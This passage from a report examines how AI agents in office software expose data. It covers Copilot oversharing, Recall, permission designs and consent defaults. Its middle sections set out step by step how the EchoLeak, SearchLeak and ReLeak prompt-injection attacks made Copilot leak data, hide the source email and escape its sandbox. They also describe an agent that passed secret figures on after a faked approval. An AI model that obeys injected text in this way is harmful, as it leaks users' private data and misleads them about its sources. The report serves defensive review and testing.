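Petri cites a finding from Concentric AI, another data security vendor, that 16 percent of business-critical data in the average tenant was overshared. This is compatible with the higher Varonis figure, which counts organisations with any exposed files rather than the share of data exposed. Help Net Security's *GenAI is exposing sensitive data at scale* reports that Copilot accessed nearly three million sensitive records per organisation in the first half of 2025. It also reports a little over 3,000 user interactions with Copilot per organisation. If both numbers cover the same period, Copilot accessed roughly 1,000 sensitive records per interaction, far more than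 anyone could have read in the answers. Users may also have been entitled to see many of those records.

Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) found that people and programs used only 2 percent of the permissions they held in customers' clouds in 2023. The figure covers cloud infrastructure, not office files, and Microsoft sold the product that measured it. Still, it suggests that permissions are a poor guide to what people do.

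The Norwegian evidence has no prevalence figures, but neither NTNU nor Datatilsynet, the country's data protection authority, was selling a remedy. NTNU decided it was not ready to give Copilot to the whole university, partly because its information management was not good enough. Datatilsynet's report on the project, *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), concluded that Copilot makes weak access control visible and greatly amplifies it. NTNU also rejected plans that depend on users behaving carefully, calling them utopian in an organisation with more than 70,000 users.

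Together, these findings are good evidence that oversharing is widespread in large organisations. The exact percentages are much less certain, and an organisation would learn more from scanning its own sites than from these figures.

### Whether anything changed

Microsoft and Petri both say that Copilot doesn't give anyone new access. Office 365 for IT Pros makes the same defence of Delve, an earlier Office app that alarmed customers by suggesting sensitive documents to their staff. It blames careless permissions in both cases.

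That argument is right about deliberate snooping. An employee who wanted to know colleagues' salaries could always have searched the shared drive, and hiding the spreadsheet in an obscure folder would have been weak protection. Restricting access to the folder protects the spreadsheet from both that employee and Copilot. The company also chose the permissions, or at least could have changed them.

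Critics reply that the effort of finding information helped protect it. The US Supreme Court recognised this idea in 1989, when it decided that the FBI could withhold a person's compiled criminal record even though the individual entries were public in courthouses around the country. The Court saw a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of scattered records, which a single computerised summary would remove.

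The critics' argument is strongest for people like the clerk, who weren't looking. Having to search also slowed thieves down. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* concedes that Copilot makes existing access "far more visible and efficient", and warns that someone who takes over one account can use AI to survey everything the account can reach. It also calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot.

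Turning on Copilot changes who is likely to see a file, even though it doesn't change who is allowed to open it. A company needs to consider this when deciding whether to turn it on. The company is responsible for its permissions, but Microsoft chose to add a tool that makes old permission mistakes much more harmful, after seeing a milder version of the problem with Delve.

### Windows Recall and Signal

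On a personal device, the agent may not need access to a file or mailbox, because it can read the screen. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new range of Windows laptops. It saves a picture of the screen every few seconds, extracts the text, and lets the user search for anything they have seen. Recall only reads and retrieves, so it is not a full AI agent in this report's sense, but an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen can also read whatever appears there.

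Microsoft first planned to turn Recall on by default. Security researchers found that early versions kept the text extracted from screenshots in an unencrypted database, which other software running under the user's account could copy. In June 2024 Microsoft made Recall opt-in and postponed it. The version released in April 2025 encrypts the screenshots and requires a face scan, fingerprint or PIN to open them. It is designed to leave out passwords and card numbers, and users can exclude apps and websites or remove Recall entirely.

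Recall reads from every app the user opens, a problem that a reviewer can find by asking which stores it reads. A reviewer who asked only what leaves the device would find little wrong, because Recall keeps its pictures on the device and does not send them to Microsoft.

The messaging app Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipients' devices can decrypt a message. Users can also set messages to disappear after a chosen time. To show a message, Signal has to decrypt it and put it on the screen, where Recall can save a searchable picture of it without breaking the encryption. Signal deletes the message when the timer ends, but it cannot delete Recall's picture.

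In May 2025 Signal responded by turning on a "screen security" setting by default in its Windows 11 app. The setting uses a Windows feature that video services rely on to stop people copying films, so a screenshot of Signal comes out blank. Signal said it had to use this workaround because Microsoft gave app developers no proper way to keep their apps out of Recall. The setting can interfere with screen readers and other accessibility tools, so Signal lets users turn it off, and a sender can't tell whether a recipient has done so.

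Encryption never protected a message from its recipient, who could always take a screenshot or photograph the screen, but the recipient had to decide to keep that particular message. Recall keeps messages without anyone making that decision, and the person who turned it on may not have been thinking about Signal. Making Recall opt-in gives no choice to the people who write to the laptop's owner.

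### Signal's wider objection to agents in operating systems

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, extended the argument to agents at the South by Southwest conference in March 2025. Her example was an agent that finds a concert, buys tickets, adds the date to a calendar and messages the user's friends. It would need access to the browser, a payment card, the calendar and the messaging app. She argued that this access comes close to complete control of the device. She also argued that a powerful enough model would probably run on a company's servers, so the data would leave the device.

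Operating systems normally keep each app's data away from other apps, and apps like Signal depend on that separation. Signal wants developers to be able to keep agents out of sensitive apps. This would protect people on both sides of a conversation, but it would also let a developer overrule a user who wants an agent to read their own messages, such as a blind user who might find that very useful.

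Microsoft has responded by putting limits around the agent. For Recall, it points to local storage, encryption and the user's choice to turn the feature on. For agents that act, it began previewing an "agent workspace" in Windows 11 in late 2025. An administrator has to turn the feature on, and an agent then runs under its own Windows account in a separate desktop session. In the first preview, agents could request access to six common folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures. After criticism, Microsoft clarified in December 2025 that Windows would prompt the user for permission before an agent could read them.

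This partly addresses Whittaker's objection, because the agent no longer starts with access to everything its user can open. But the Documents folder alone may hold tax returns, medical letters and exported chats. The preview also doesn't give Signal the developer-level control it asked for. Windows features change quickly between previews, so a reviewer should check the folders and prompts on the exact version the organisation will install.

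### Hiding sites from Copilot

The lasting fix for oversharing is to correct the permissions, which can take months in a large company. Microsoft offers Restricted Content Discovery as a stopgap. An administrator marks a SharePoint site, and SharePoint flags each file on it to be left out of Copilot and organisation-wide search. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, permissions stay the same, so anyone who could open the files still can.

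The control doesn't cover OneDrive, where employees keep their own work files, or stop Copilot from summarising a document that is already open in Word. On a site with more than 500,000 items, it can take over a week to have full effect, so marking the site on the day Copilot arrives is too late.

Copilot also used to be able to find files on a restricted site if the user had opened them recently. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it was ending this exception and removing Copilot's buttons from restricted sites. Customers did not have to change anything, so a test from before late July may not show what the setting does now.

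More basically, administrators have to know which sites to mark. Human resources and finance are obvious, but many overshared files are in places nobody has thought about for years. An earlier Microsoft control, Restricted SharePoint Search, instead limits search to a list of approved sites. That excludes forgotten sites but makes search much less useful for everyone. Office 365 for IT Pros calls it "horrible but expedient" and prefers Restricted Content Discovery, with a data loss prevention policy as a second line of defence. Such a policy can stop Copilot from using files with a given sensitivity label, although Office 365 for IT Pros reported in February 2026 that a fault had let Copilot use some confidential emails anyway.

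### Permissions for each resource and action

Hiding a site from an agent still leaves it with access to everything else. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) proposes much smaller permissions. It notes that an agent asked to add one calendar event usually gets access to the whole calendar, so it can also read, change or delete other events. In the paper's prototype, each permission pairs a resource with an action. For example, permission to read July 2026 does not let the agent change anything in July or look at August.

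The calendar's developer has to describe its resources as a tree of years, months and days, and write a function that states what each request needs. AC4A intercepts the request and subtracts what the user has granted from what it needs. Suppose the agent asks for events from 1 January to 15 February, and the calendar works in whole months:

- needed: read January, read February
- granted: read January
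- remaining: read February

Because something remains, AC4A blocks the request. It can then ask the user for the missing permission or suggest a way round it.

The developer also writes the subtraction function, and a mistake in it can undo the protection. Sharma and Grossman say the check is sound as long as the function never returns anything beyond the original need. That condition is too weak, because a function that always returns nothing would satisfy it and allow every request. The function must also never drop a need that the user's permissions don't cover.

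AC4A hides parts of a web page before a browser agent sees the page. Anything without a rule stays visible, so a redesigned page could expose data that an old rule hid. Like other forms of least privilege, AC4A limits the damage from a prompt injection but can't prevent one.

Small permissions help only if people choose them well. *AC4A* assumes that they do, but *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) casts doubt on this. In its user study, 97 percent of participants shared more than they needed to at least once, and fewer than a fifth made appropriate choices for at least 90 percent of the data types they were asked about. But participants were mostly careful with sensitive data, and some became more cautious after seeing the agent make mistakes. To save users effort, AC4A can have a language model suggest permissions for them to approve. It also has a mode that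 grants whatever the agent turns out to need, which Sharma and Grossman say is not secure.

### A separate account for the agent

A vendor can also give the agent its own account, as Microsoft does in its Windows preview and Google does with the Gemini agent it began previewing in October 2026. A separate account can start with no access. If the clerk then shares only a folder of supplier contracts with it, the agent can't open the salary spreadsheet, even though the clerk can. Logs can also show whether the clerk or the agent opened a file, which is hard to tell when both use the same identity.

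This suits an older product better than AC4A does, because office suites already let users share a folder with another account. But it brings back the old sharing problems. If the company adds the agent to a group that includes all staff, the agent gets access to every file open to that group, including the 150 in the hypothetical company. Folders that people share for one task may stay shared for years.

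When an agent works for several people, the product has to check the permissions of the person asking as well as the agent's own. Otherwise, if the finance director and the clerk both share folders with the agent, the clerk's question could bring up the director's files, because the agent is allowed to read them. A reviewer can test this by planting a file that only one of two users may read, then asking the agent about it as the other user.

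## Testing whether outside content can steer the agent

Tracing what an agent can read shows what data could leak. To find out whether an outsider could cause a leak, a reviewer also needs to list every place where an outsider can put text that the agent will read, and every route by which data can leave.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. For the purchasing clerk's agent, the lists might begin like this:

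| Part of the product | Where an outsider can write | What private data it holds | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Any incoming email | Past messages | A reply or forwarded message |
| Calendar | An invitation | Meeting notes, attendees | An invitation to an outside guest |
| Shared drive | A file from a supplier | Contracts, the salary spreadsheet | A sharing link |
| Web search | Any page the agent opens | None | Search terms, page addresses |
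| Support tickets | A customer's ticket | Other customers' tickets | A reply to the customer |
| Chat panel | A link that fills in the question | Past questions and answers | Images and links in the answer |

The mailbox alone has all three elements, but they can also come from different rows. For example, a web page could contain instructions to find the salary spreadsheet and copy its figures into a calendar invitation.

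Outsiders can usually plant text in more places than people expect. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests built on real agent applications, lets attackers plant it in product reviews, invoice notes, server logs and the feed from a home camera. Among the ways data can get out, images are easy to miss. A browser loads an image by requesting an address, and that address can contain other text, such as a password. Whoever runs the server at that address can read the password in the server's logs, even though the user never knowingly sent it.

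Meta turned a similar analysis into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should do no more than two of the following: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions or another reliable check on them. The rule is broader than the trifecta because it also covers harm that doesn't require data to leave, such as an agent deleting files or paying a false invoice.

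Willison objected that an agent that takes untrustworthy input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Meta replied that its private-data condition also covers access to any sensitive system. It also changed the label on such combinations in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

An email agent that reads strangers' messages, searches old mail and sends replies breaks the rule. The vendor could have it write drafts for the clerk to send, which removes the third element if the agent has no other way to send data out. Microsoft 365 Copilot had several other ways to send data out.

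### EchoLeak

Only a company's own employees can open Copilot and type a question, so it might seem that outsiders can't give it instructions. Aim Labs, the research team of a security firm, found in January 2025 that they could do so by email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the team's own account, from which Willison's post takes its title, describes how the attack got past four of Microsoft's protections. In general terms, it worked like this:

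1. The attacker sent an email whose instructions seemed to address the employee and never mentioned AI. Microsoft's classifier, which screens for prompt injections, let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot's search retrieved the email. The team made this more likely by writing a long email with passages on many common workplace topics.
3. The model followed the instructions, picked out something sensitive from the material in front of it, and put it in the address of an image. Copilot normally removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
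4. The employee's browser would load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from any address it received, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The fourth protection was that Copilot cites its sources, which might have alerted the employee. But the email included an instruction never to refer to the email, and Copilot followed it.

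Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, though they do have to ask Copilot something that brings up the email. Ravia says that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack.

Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data. He compares the email to a low-privilege program that gets a more privileged one to open files for it, which is another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

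### SearchLeak

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack that began with a link instead of an email. Copilot's search page accepts a query in its web address, so a link can open the page with a search already filled in. Copilot treated that text as instructions as well as search terms. When an employee clicked an attacker's link, Copilot therefore searched the employee's mailbox on the attacker's behalf.

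The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so a filter that checks a site's reputation or an employee trained to look at the domain would probably have let it pass. Copilot made any web code in its answers harmless, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. Bing's image search, which was on the list of approved sites, then fetched the attacker's address, delivering the data.

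The most urgent targets were login codes and password-reset links, which may still be valid when the attacker reads them. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, it scored only 6.5 on CVSS, the standard ten-point severity scale, because the victim had to click. Varonis had used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot in 2025, and Microsoft had patched that flaw in January 2026. Varonis was surprised that the technique still worked on the business version, which is supposed to have more protection.

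### ReLeak

Aim Labs had become Cato AI Labs after the network security company Cato Networks bought its parent firm. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) announced in *ReLeak* that the team had found three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. All three started with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, but they sent the data out in different ways.

The first used Bing again. Copilot put the data in an image address, the browser loaded the image, and Microsoft's servers forwarded the data. SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed a click, according to the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026).

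In the second, Copilot saved the data inside a link in a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that it created. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and they sent the data out as they did so. In the team's tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.

The third used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in a sandbox, an area meant to be isolated. According to Microsoft's documentation, such sandboxes allowed no network traffic in or out, but the researchers got around the restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Customers can also use the interpreter in agents they build with Microsoft's tools, although Antipov says nobody has confirmed that those agents were vulnerable.

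| Flaw | Assumption that failed | What the user had to do | When Microsoft fixed it | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | Only employees can instruct Copilot | Ask Copilot a question that brought up the email | By June 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824 | Text in a search link is only a search term | Click one link | By June 2026 | None, according to Microsoft |
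| ReLeak, Bing images, CVE-2026-124115 | An image request to Bing goes no further | Ask Copilot a question that brought up the email | 15 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, created files, CVE-2026-124132 | A file nobody opens sends nothing | The same | 11 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, code interpreter, CVE-2026-78501 | The sandbox has no network connection | The same | 17 September 2026 | None known to Cato |

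Microsoft made all five fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3, and Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) gives the code interpreter flaw 8.6.

### Patching one route at a time

These fixes stopped each researcher's attack, and Microsoft could protect every customer at once, which it could not have done with software that customers run themselves. But the next attack needed only one new route out, or an old one that the last fix had not fully closed. The clearest example is Bing's image search, a route that Varonis published in June 2026. Cato's team reported a working variant by 20 August, and Microsoft closed the route on 15 November, at least 87 days later.

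The other two ReLeak routes relied on Copilot being able to create files and run code. Each such feature adds a row to the reviewer's table, and someone has to check again how data could leave through it. Copilot still read strangers' emails alongside private files, because customers pay for that. Faisal quotes the Cato team's conclusion, a year after EchoLeak, that "too little progress has been made".

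Five flaws in eighteen months don't show that Copilot is becoming less secure. The number of published flaws depends partly on how many people are looking, and Cato and Varonis both sell products that protect companies against such attacks. The flaws may even show that attacks have become harder, since each one had to combine several weaknesses. Nobody has reported a victim, but that is only somewhat reassuring, because in several of these attacks the data left through Microsoft's own servers, where a customer could hardly have seen it.

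Researchers published related problems in August 2026. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) reports that Rubrik Zero Labs used one Word document to get out of Copilot's sandbox and into Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covers CoSnitch, another Varonis discovery, which combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory. Such entries matter for Meta's rule because it counts the three elements within a session and lets an agent start afresh in a new one. If the agent has a lasting memory, an instruction it read on Monday can still influence a session on Friday that contains no outside text.

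A vendor can reduce the number of routes instead of repairing each one. Varonis recommends checking whether each site on the approved list will fetch an address that someone else supplies. Any site that does can forward data to an attacker. Running this check after EchoLeak would have revealed Bing as well as Teams, because both were on the list that Ravia published in 2025. The vendor could also stop Copilot's answers from loading any outside images, though the answers would look somewhat worse.

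### Browsers and the same-origin policy

An agent in a browser can read from and send data to more places, because it can use any site where its user is logged in. Browsers normally keep those sites apart with the same-origin policy, which stops code from one website from reading another's data. For example, a recipe site open in one tab can't see the bank account open in the next. Two pages have the same origin if they share a protocol, host name and port, which usually means they belong to the same site.

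The policy restricts websites' code but not the user, who can read a bank balance and type it into a comment on the recipe site. A browser agent acts as the user. It reads the recipe page as text, and if that text leads it to open the bank's page and report what it finds, each step looks to the browser like something the user could have done. The bank receives an ordinary request from a logged-in customer.

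Brave, which makes a browser and was developing its own agent, showed in August 2025 that text on a web page could steer Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a comment on the discussion site Reddit. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted both the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete, and Brave later said the second was too.

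Brave's attack needed the user to be logged in to Gmail. Logging the agent out of everything restores much of the old protection, since an outsider's text can then lead it only to public pages. But an agent that can't log in can't book a trip or answer an email, and people want agents largely for tasks like these.

Vendors have therefore concentrated on making the model harder to fool. Anthropic published unusually specific figures for its browser agent. In August 2025 it tried 123 attacks and reported that 23.6 percent succeeded without its protections and 11.2 percent with them. In November 2025 it tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against a program that could adapt its attacks and had 100 attempts at each scenario. It reported a success rate of about 1 percent, which it said was still a meaningful risk. Because the two tests differed, the drop from 11.2 to 1 percent doesn't precisely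 measure improvement. Anthropic has since replaced both models, so a buyer should ask for the figure for the model now in the product.

The buyer should also ask how many attempts the attacker had, because a rate for single attempts understates the risk from a criminal who can send a thousand emails. If each attempt had an independent 11.2 percent chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 70 percent of the time. The real figure may be lower because attempts aren't independent, and a defence that stops an attack once may stop it every time.

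### How well automated tests find attacks

Few organisations have a research team like Cato's. Many instead use a red-teaming service, a tool that writes attacks, delivers them to the agent and reports which worked. If none worked, either the agent resisted or the tool was not good enough to find the weakness, and readers usually can't tell which from the report.

Zhou and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, tested the services themselves. They set up ten open-source applications, including an email assistant, an online shop and a banking assistant, and wrote 46 scenarios for them. Each scenario specifies a security rule, what the attacker may do and what counts as breaking the rule. A separate program checks what happened, for instance by looking for real customer data in outgoing email, because an agent can report a leak that didn't occur. Each of four services attempted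 every scenario three times, for a total of 552 runs.

| Service | Successful runs out of 138 | Success rate | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 | 25.4% | 15 |
| Dreadnode | 35 | 25.4% | 15 |
| Promptfoo | 35 | 25.4% | 14 |
| DeepTeam | 29 | 21.0% | 12 |

Together the services broke 18 of the 46 scenarios. All four broke 12 of these, so running a second service added something, but less than one might hope. Four scenarios were broken by only one service, in a single run each.

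The email assistant is the closest match to the clerk's mailbox. It sent phishing emails in all 12 runs and leaked secrets from earlier mail in 11 of 12. It leaked values from its private knowledge base in only one of 12, the run by Dreadnode, so a company that had used any other service would have seen no leak from the knowledge base.

These rates are weak evidence of how secure a current product is. The applications ran on GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, small models from 2025. A stronger model might have resisted more of the attacks. The attacks could also have been stronger. Zhou and colleagues used GPT models to write them because some newer models may refuse to. When the attacker had to plant text for the agent to find, they allowed only one injection per attempt, while a real attacker can keep sending emails.

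### What a clean test report can show

No service broke any of the other 28 scenarios. Some of these may be secure, at least with the models used, and others may be vulnerable to attacks the services didn't try. The paper's case studies include examples of why it is hard to tell which are which.

One concerns Clawith, a workplace system with several agents. One agent, Morty, serves a group of ordinary employees, and another, Meeseeks, holds a confidential memo about a company takeover. Promptfoo, playing an ordinary employee, asked Morty for the figures in the memo, and Morty refused. Promptfoo then claimed that the project lead had approved, and supplied a made-up quotation. Morty accepted the claim without checking it and asked Meeseeks for the figures without saying who wanted them. Meeseeks provided them, and Morty posted them to the group.

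In the main results, Promptfoo had failed to break the system in this scenario in all three of its runs. A company that stopped there would have had a clean report on a system the same tool could break. The case also shows why the reviewer's list of private stores needs to include other agents the agent can contact.

In the banking case, Promptfoo planted a note in an invoice to redirect the payment. The assistant chose the attacker as the payee, filled in the payment method and asked its user to confirm. The run ended there and, under the scenario's rule, correctly counted as a failed attack because no money had moved. But the injection had succeeded in everything except getting the user's confirmation. A report that gave only "passed" would hide that the user was the only remaining protection.

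Repeating a test helps with the first of these problems. If an attack works one time in three, three runs in a row will still come back clean about 30 percent of the time. Twelve clean runs rule out only success rates above about 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 clean runs. PyRIT's runs averaged two minutes and used between half a cent and two cents' worth of text from a cheap model, so 300 of them would take about ten hours and cost under $6, plus the cost of running the agent itself. These limits apply only to the attacks the tool can write, so a better attack might still succeed against an agent that passed all 300 runs.

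A reviewer can check the testing tool by first running it on a test copy of the product with a protection removed, where it should succeed. If it finds nothing there, its clean report on the real product is weak evidence of safety. The reviewer should also plant fake secrets in each private store, look for them in an outside server's logs, and keep watching for a while after the conversation ends. A tester who read only Copilot's answers would have missed the ReLeak files, which sent their data up to eight minutes later.

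Replaying published attacks after a patch is useful, but it mostly confirms that the patch works. Antipov says the Cato team found the ReLeak flaws with the help of AI agents, which wrote tests, studied Copilot's refusals and used them to change the next attempt. Running a fixed list of old attacks in September 2026 could have found no flaws while the Bing and file routes were both open.

A test report with no successful attacks is good evidence only that certain attacks, entering at certain points, failed to cause certain effects in a given version of the product. It can't show that no outsider can steer the agent. The report should list the attacks, entry points, effects tested for and product version, along with the number of attempts and the settings.

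### Filters

A filter can screen what the agent reads or what it produces. Screening the input is the easiest protection to add to an existing product because nothing else has to change, and it stops careless attacks. But Microsoft's classifier failed against EchoLeak and, according to Faisal, against all three ReLeak attacks.

Ravia blames a shortage of realistic examples to train such classifiers on, but a harder problem is that much legitimate email consists of instructions. "Please send me the latest price list" could be a normal request from a customer or an attack, depending on who sent it and what the price list contains. A filter strict enough to stop every such message would make the agent useless to a purchasing clerk.

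Screening the output is more promising because a rule such as "load no outside images" doesn't depend on guessing anyone's intentions. The screening still has to cover every way of writing a link, which Microsoft's didn't in 2025. It also has to run before the browser displays anything, and in SearchLeak it ran too late. Varonis advises vendors to treat an answer as untrusted while it is still arriving.

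### Confirmation before sending

If the agent asks the user before it sends, pays or deletes something, the user can stop an injected instruction before it causes harm. The banking assistant's request for confirmation gave the user that chance. This works only if the request shows the real recipient and content, and if the user reads it instead of clicking through.

Another limit is that a confirmation step covers only the routes for sending data that somebody has already listed. In the Copilot cases, those routes were loading an image and saving a file. Nobody designed these actions as ways of sending data, so they would not have triggered a confirmation request. Confirmation suits emails and payments, where the moment of sending is obvious, but everything else also needs an output filter.

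### Separating untrusted content from control

CaMeL, the 2025 design from Google and ETH Zurich, reduces the harm that can result when a model is fooled. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to find the price in the packaging supplier's last email and send it to the finance director. One model receives only the clerk's request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the price and send it to the director. A second model reads the email and extracts the price, but it has no tools and can't add a step to the program. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the salary spreadsheet, the program still has no step that does so.

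An attacker might still try to change the data instead of the steps, for example by getting the second model to return a false address when the program looks one up. The interpreter that runs the program therefore records where each value came from. Before sending anything, it checks a rule, such as one that forbids sending private files to an address taken from a stranger's email. Such a rule can catch events like Ravia's scope violation, because the interpreter has a record that the instruction and the private data came from different sources.

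CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. The second model could return the wrong price or a misleading summary, and the interpreter would pass it on. Somebody also has to write the rules, and rules that are too strict would bring back constant requests for confirmation. The design also doesn't suit requests where the next step depends on the content, such as "deal with whatever has come in this morning".

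In its designers' own tests, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking work, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the protection. It also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. A vendor adopting it would still have to describe every action in an old product precisely enough for the interpreter to check it.

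Most vendors adding an agent to an existing product can use a smaller version of this idea. When the clerk asks for a summary of a stranger's email, the vendor can have it written by a model that has no tools and sees no other mail, then display the result as plain text without links or images. Instructions in the email could then corrupt the summary but affect nothing else. This doesn't help with questions that draw on both strangers' emails and private files, which are the questions Microsoft sells Copilot to answer. For those, a vendor without something like CaMeL has to rely on filters and user confirmation, and should expect researchers to find another way to get data out.

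## Choosing the default and asking for consent

Testing can reduce the risk that an outsider steers an agent, but some risk remains. The vendor has to decide who takes on that risk and whether they agree to it first. The default setting determines both for anyone who never opens the settings page.

### Four ways to introduce a feature

Google used all four common approaches in 2026. In January, it gave Google Meet hosts a switch that starts AI note-taking at every meeting they host, and left it off by default (Google, 2026). With an opt-in like this, everyone who has the feature running chose it, so their consent is easy to show later. However, hosts who never hear of the switch don't get the feature.

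With an opt-out, the vendor turns the feature on and tells people how to turn it off. How much choice this gives people depends largely on the notice. An administrator who reads about a change two months ahead has time to decide, while a clerk who never reads the vendor's blog finds out when the feature appears.

Some features are always on. In May, Google released a feature in Classroom, its service for schools, with no admin control or user setting. Always-on features are the easiest to support, and this approach suits protections such as spam filtering, but people who object to a feature can avoid it only by no longer using the product.

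A vendor can also bundle a new feature with older ones under a single switch. This keeps the settings page short, but people can refuse the new feature only by giving up the old ones.

Vendors mainly argue that features should be on by default because people won't find them otherwise. Google said it was changing its note-taking settings "to help users remember to capture notes". Someone who has never seen a summary of a long email thread can't easily judge whether it would help, and may never look for the setting. On the other side, the US digital rights group EFF says in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that people should always be able to opt out of AI training. It says only that it would be "really nice" to be able to remove the AI features themselves.

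### Google's changes from September to November 2026

Google soon turned the Meet setting on by default for some customers. In February, its *New 'Take notes for me' configuration in the Admin console* (2026) announced a test in which notes would start automatically in meetings of three or more people. The setting was on by default for customers in an early-access programme. In July, Google extended that default to everyone on its Business Standard and Business Plus plans, but left the setting off for Enterprise, Frontline Plus and education customers.

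Google gave no reason in its notice for treating the plans differently. The reason may be that large customers have lawyers and security staff who would object. If so, the feature is on for the companies least likely to have anyone to review such changes.

Google first said that users would see no change before 21 September, then moved the date to 29 September, according to Digital Matters' *Gemini Defaults in Google Workspace* (2026), a guide for administrators. The guide lists three other Gemini features that were already on by default in September: an image app, a desktop app for Windows, and connectors to seven outside business apps. The connectors need the closest review because they can bring customer records, accounts and project data into Gemini.

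Gmail followed on 10 November, when Google (2026) began giving all adult users of Workspace, its office suite, two features that only personal accounts and some Workspace plans had before. One puts a summary at the top of long email threads, and the other, "Help me write", drafts or rewrites messages. Google said they "will be ON by default and can be disabled by the user".

They are on only for people who have Gmail's "smart features" turned on. Google leaves those features off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and on by default elsewhere. Google already runs the same product as an opt-in in those places, so it would be hard to argue that an opt-in is impractical.

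Administrators can choose a different default for their company, but *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026) describes that choice as "a default, not a lock", because employees can change their own settings. Only the two larger Enterprise plans and a few education plans include a separate switch that turns Gemini off in Gmail alone.

### Whether Gemini's controls are all or nothing

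Hawkins (2026) wanted Gemini to build tables in Google Sheets but not to read his email. In *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, he complained that Google made him take both or neither. He conceded that a single switch suits the many people who only want to turn Gemini off.

Google's own description is a little more complicated. Thread summaries need two settings to be on, and turning off either one removes them:

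| Setting | What else goes when a user turns it off |
|---|---|
| Smart features in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Sorting of mail into Primary, Social and Promotions; suggested text and replies; parcel and travel cards |
| Smart features in Google Workspace | Gemini's summaries, drafts and search across Workspace; personalised file search; Gmail bookings in Calendar |

Someone who wants no Gemini can turn off the Workspace setting and keep the sorted inbox, as Engadget's *How to de-Gemini your Google apps* recommends. Hawkins could instead turn off the Gmail setting, which would remove the summaries and keep Gemini in Sheets. But he would also lose his inbox tabs, and Gemini could still search his mail when he asked it something. "All or nothing" is an exaggeration, but he is right that no personal setting does what he wants.

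AI features are harder to refuse when turning them off also disables older features. Engadget found that turning everything off also removed spelling and grammar corrections, and concluded that Google's design actively discourages people from disabling Gemini. On a work account, Engadget still saw Gemini in Docs and Sheets after turning the Workspace setting off, and said only an administrator could remove it. A reviewer should test each switch from an ordinary employee's account instead of relying on the help page.

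### Microsoft's change to Teams

Moore (2026) reported in *Microsoft makes major AI U-turn following user revolt* that Microsoft would let users of Teams, its meeting software, turn off Copilot, Facilitator (an AI agent that takes notes and answers questions in meetings) and automatic recaps. SC Media reported that the rollout had begun in early July 2026.

Microsoft's notices to administrators describe a smaller change. Microsoft (2026) first announced the control on 22 May, for release in June, then postponed it several times. The final version of the notice, dated 26 August, gave a release date of mid to late September, so the July reports were premature. Microsoft's *Copilot in Teams meetings* (2025) had already announced a similar control for September 2025.

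Microsoft didn't turn anything off by default either. It added a button that organisers and presenters with a Copilot licence can use during a meeting. Everyone else sees an indicator showing whether the AI is active.

The notice also changed between May and August. Microsoft dropped recaps from the list of things the button controls, and added that turning off the AI would also turn off recording and transcription. Starting a transcript turns the AI on, so a company that has to keep transcripts of certain meetings can't have them without the AI. Hawkins disliked the same kind of bundling in Gmail.

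### What the Firefox figures show

Mozilla added a switch for every AI feature in its Firefox browser. Its chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), says in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that he had it built quickly after users reacted badly to his talk of bringing AI into the browser. In the months after its release, he writes, about 1 percent of users turned off all the AI features and 3 percent turned off particular ones.

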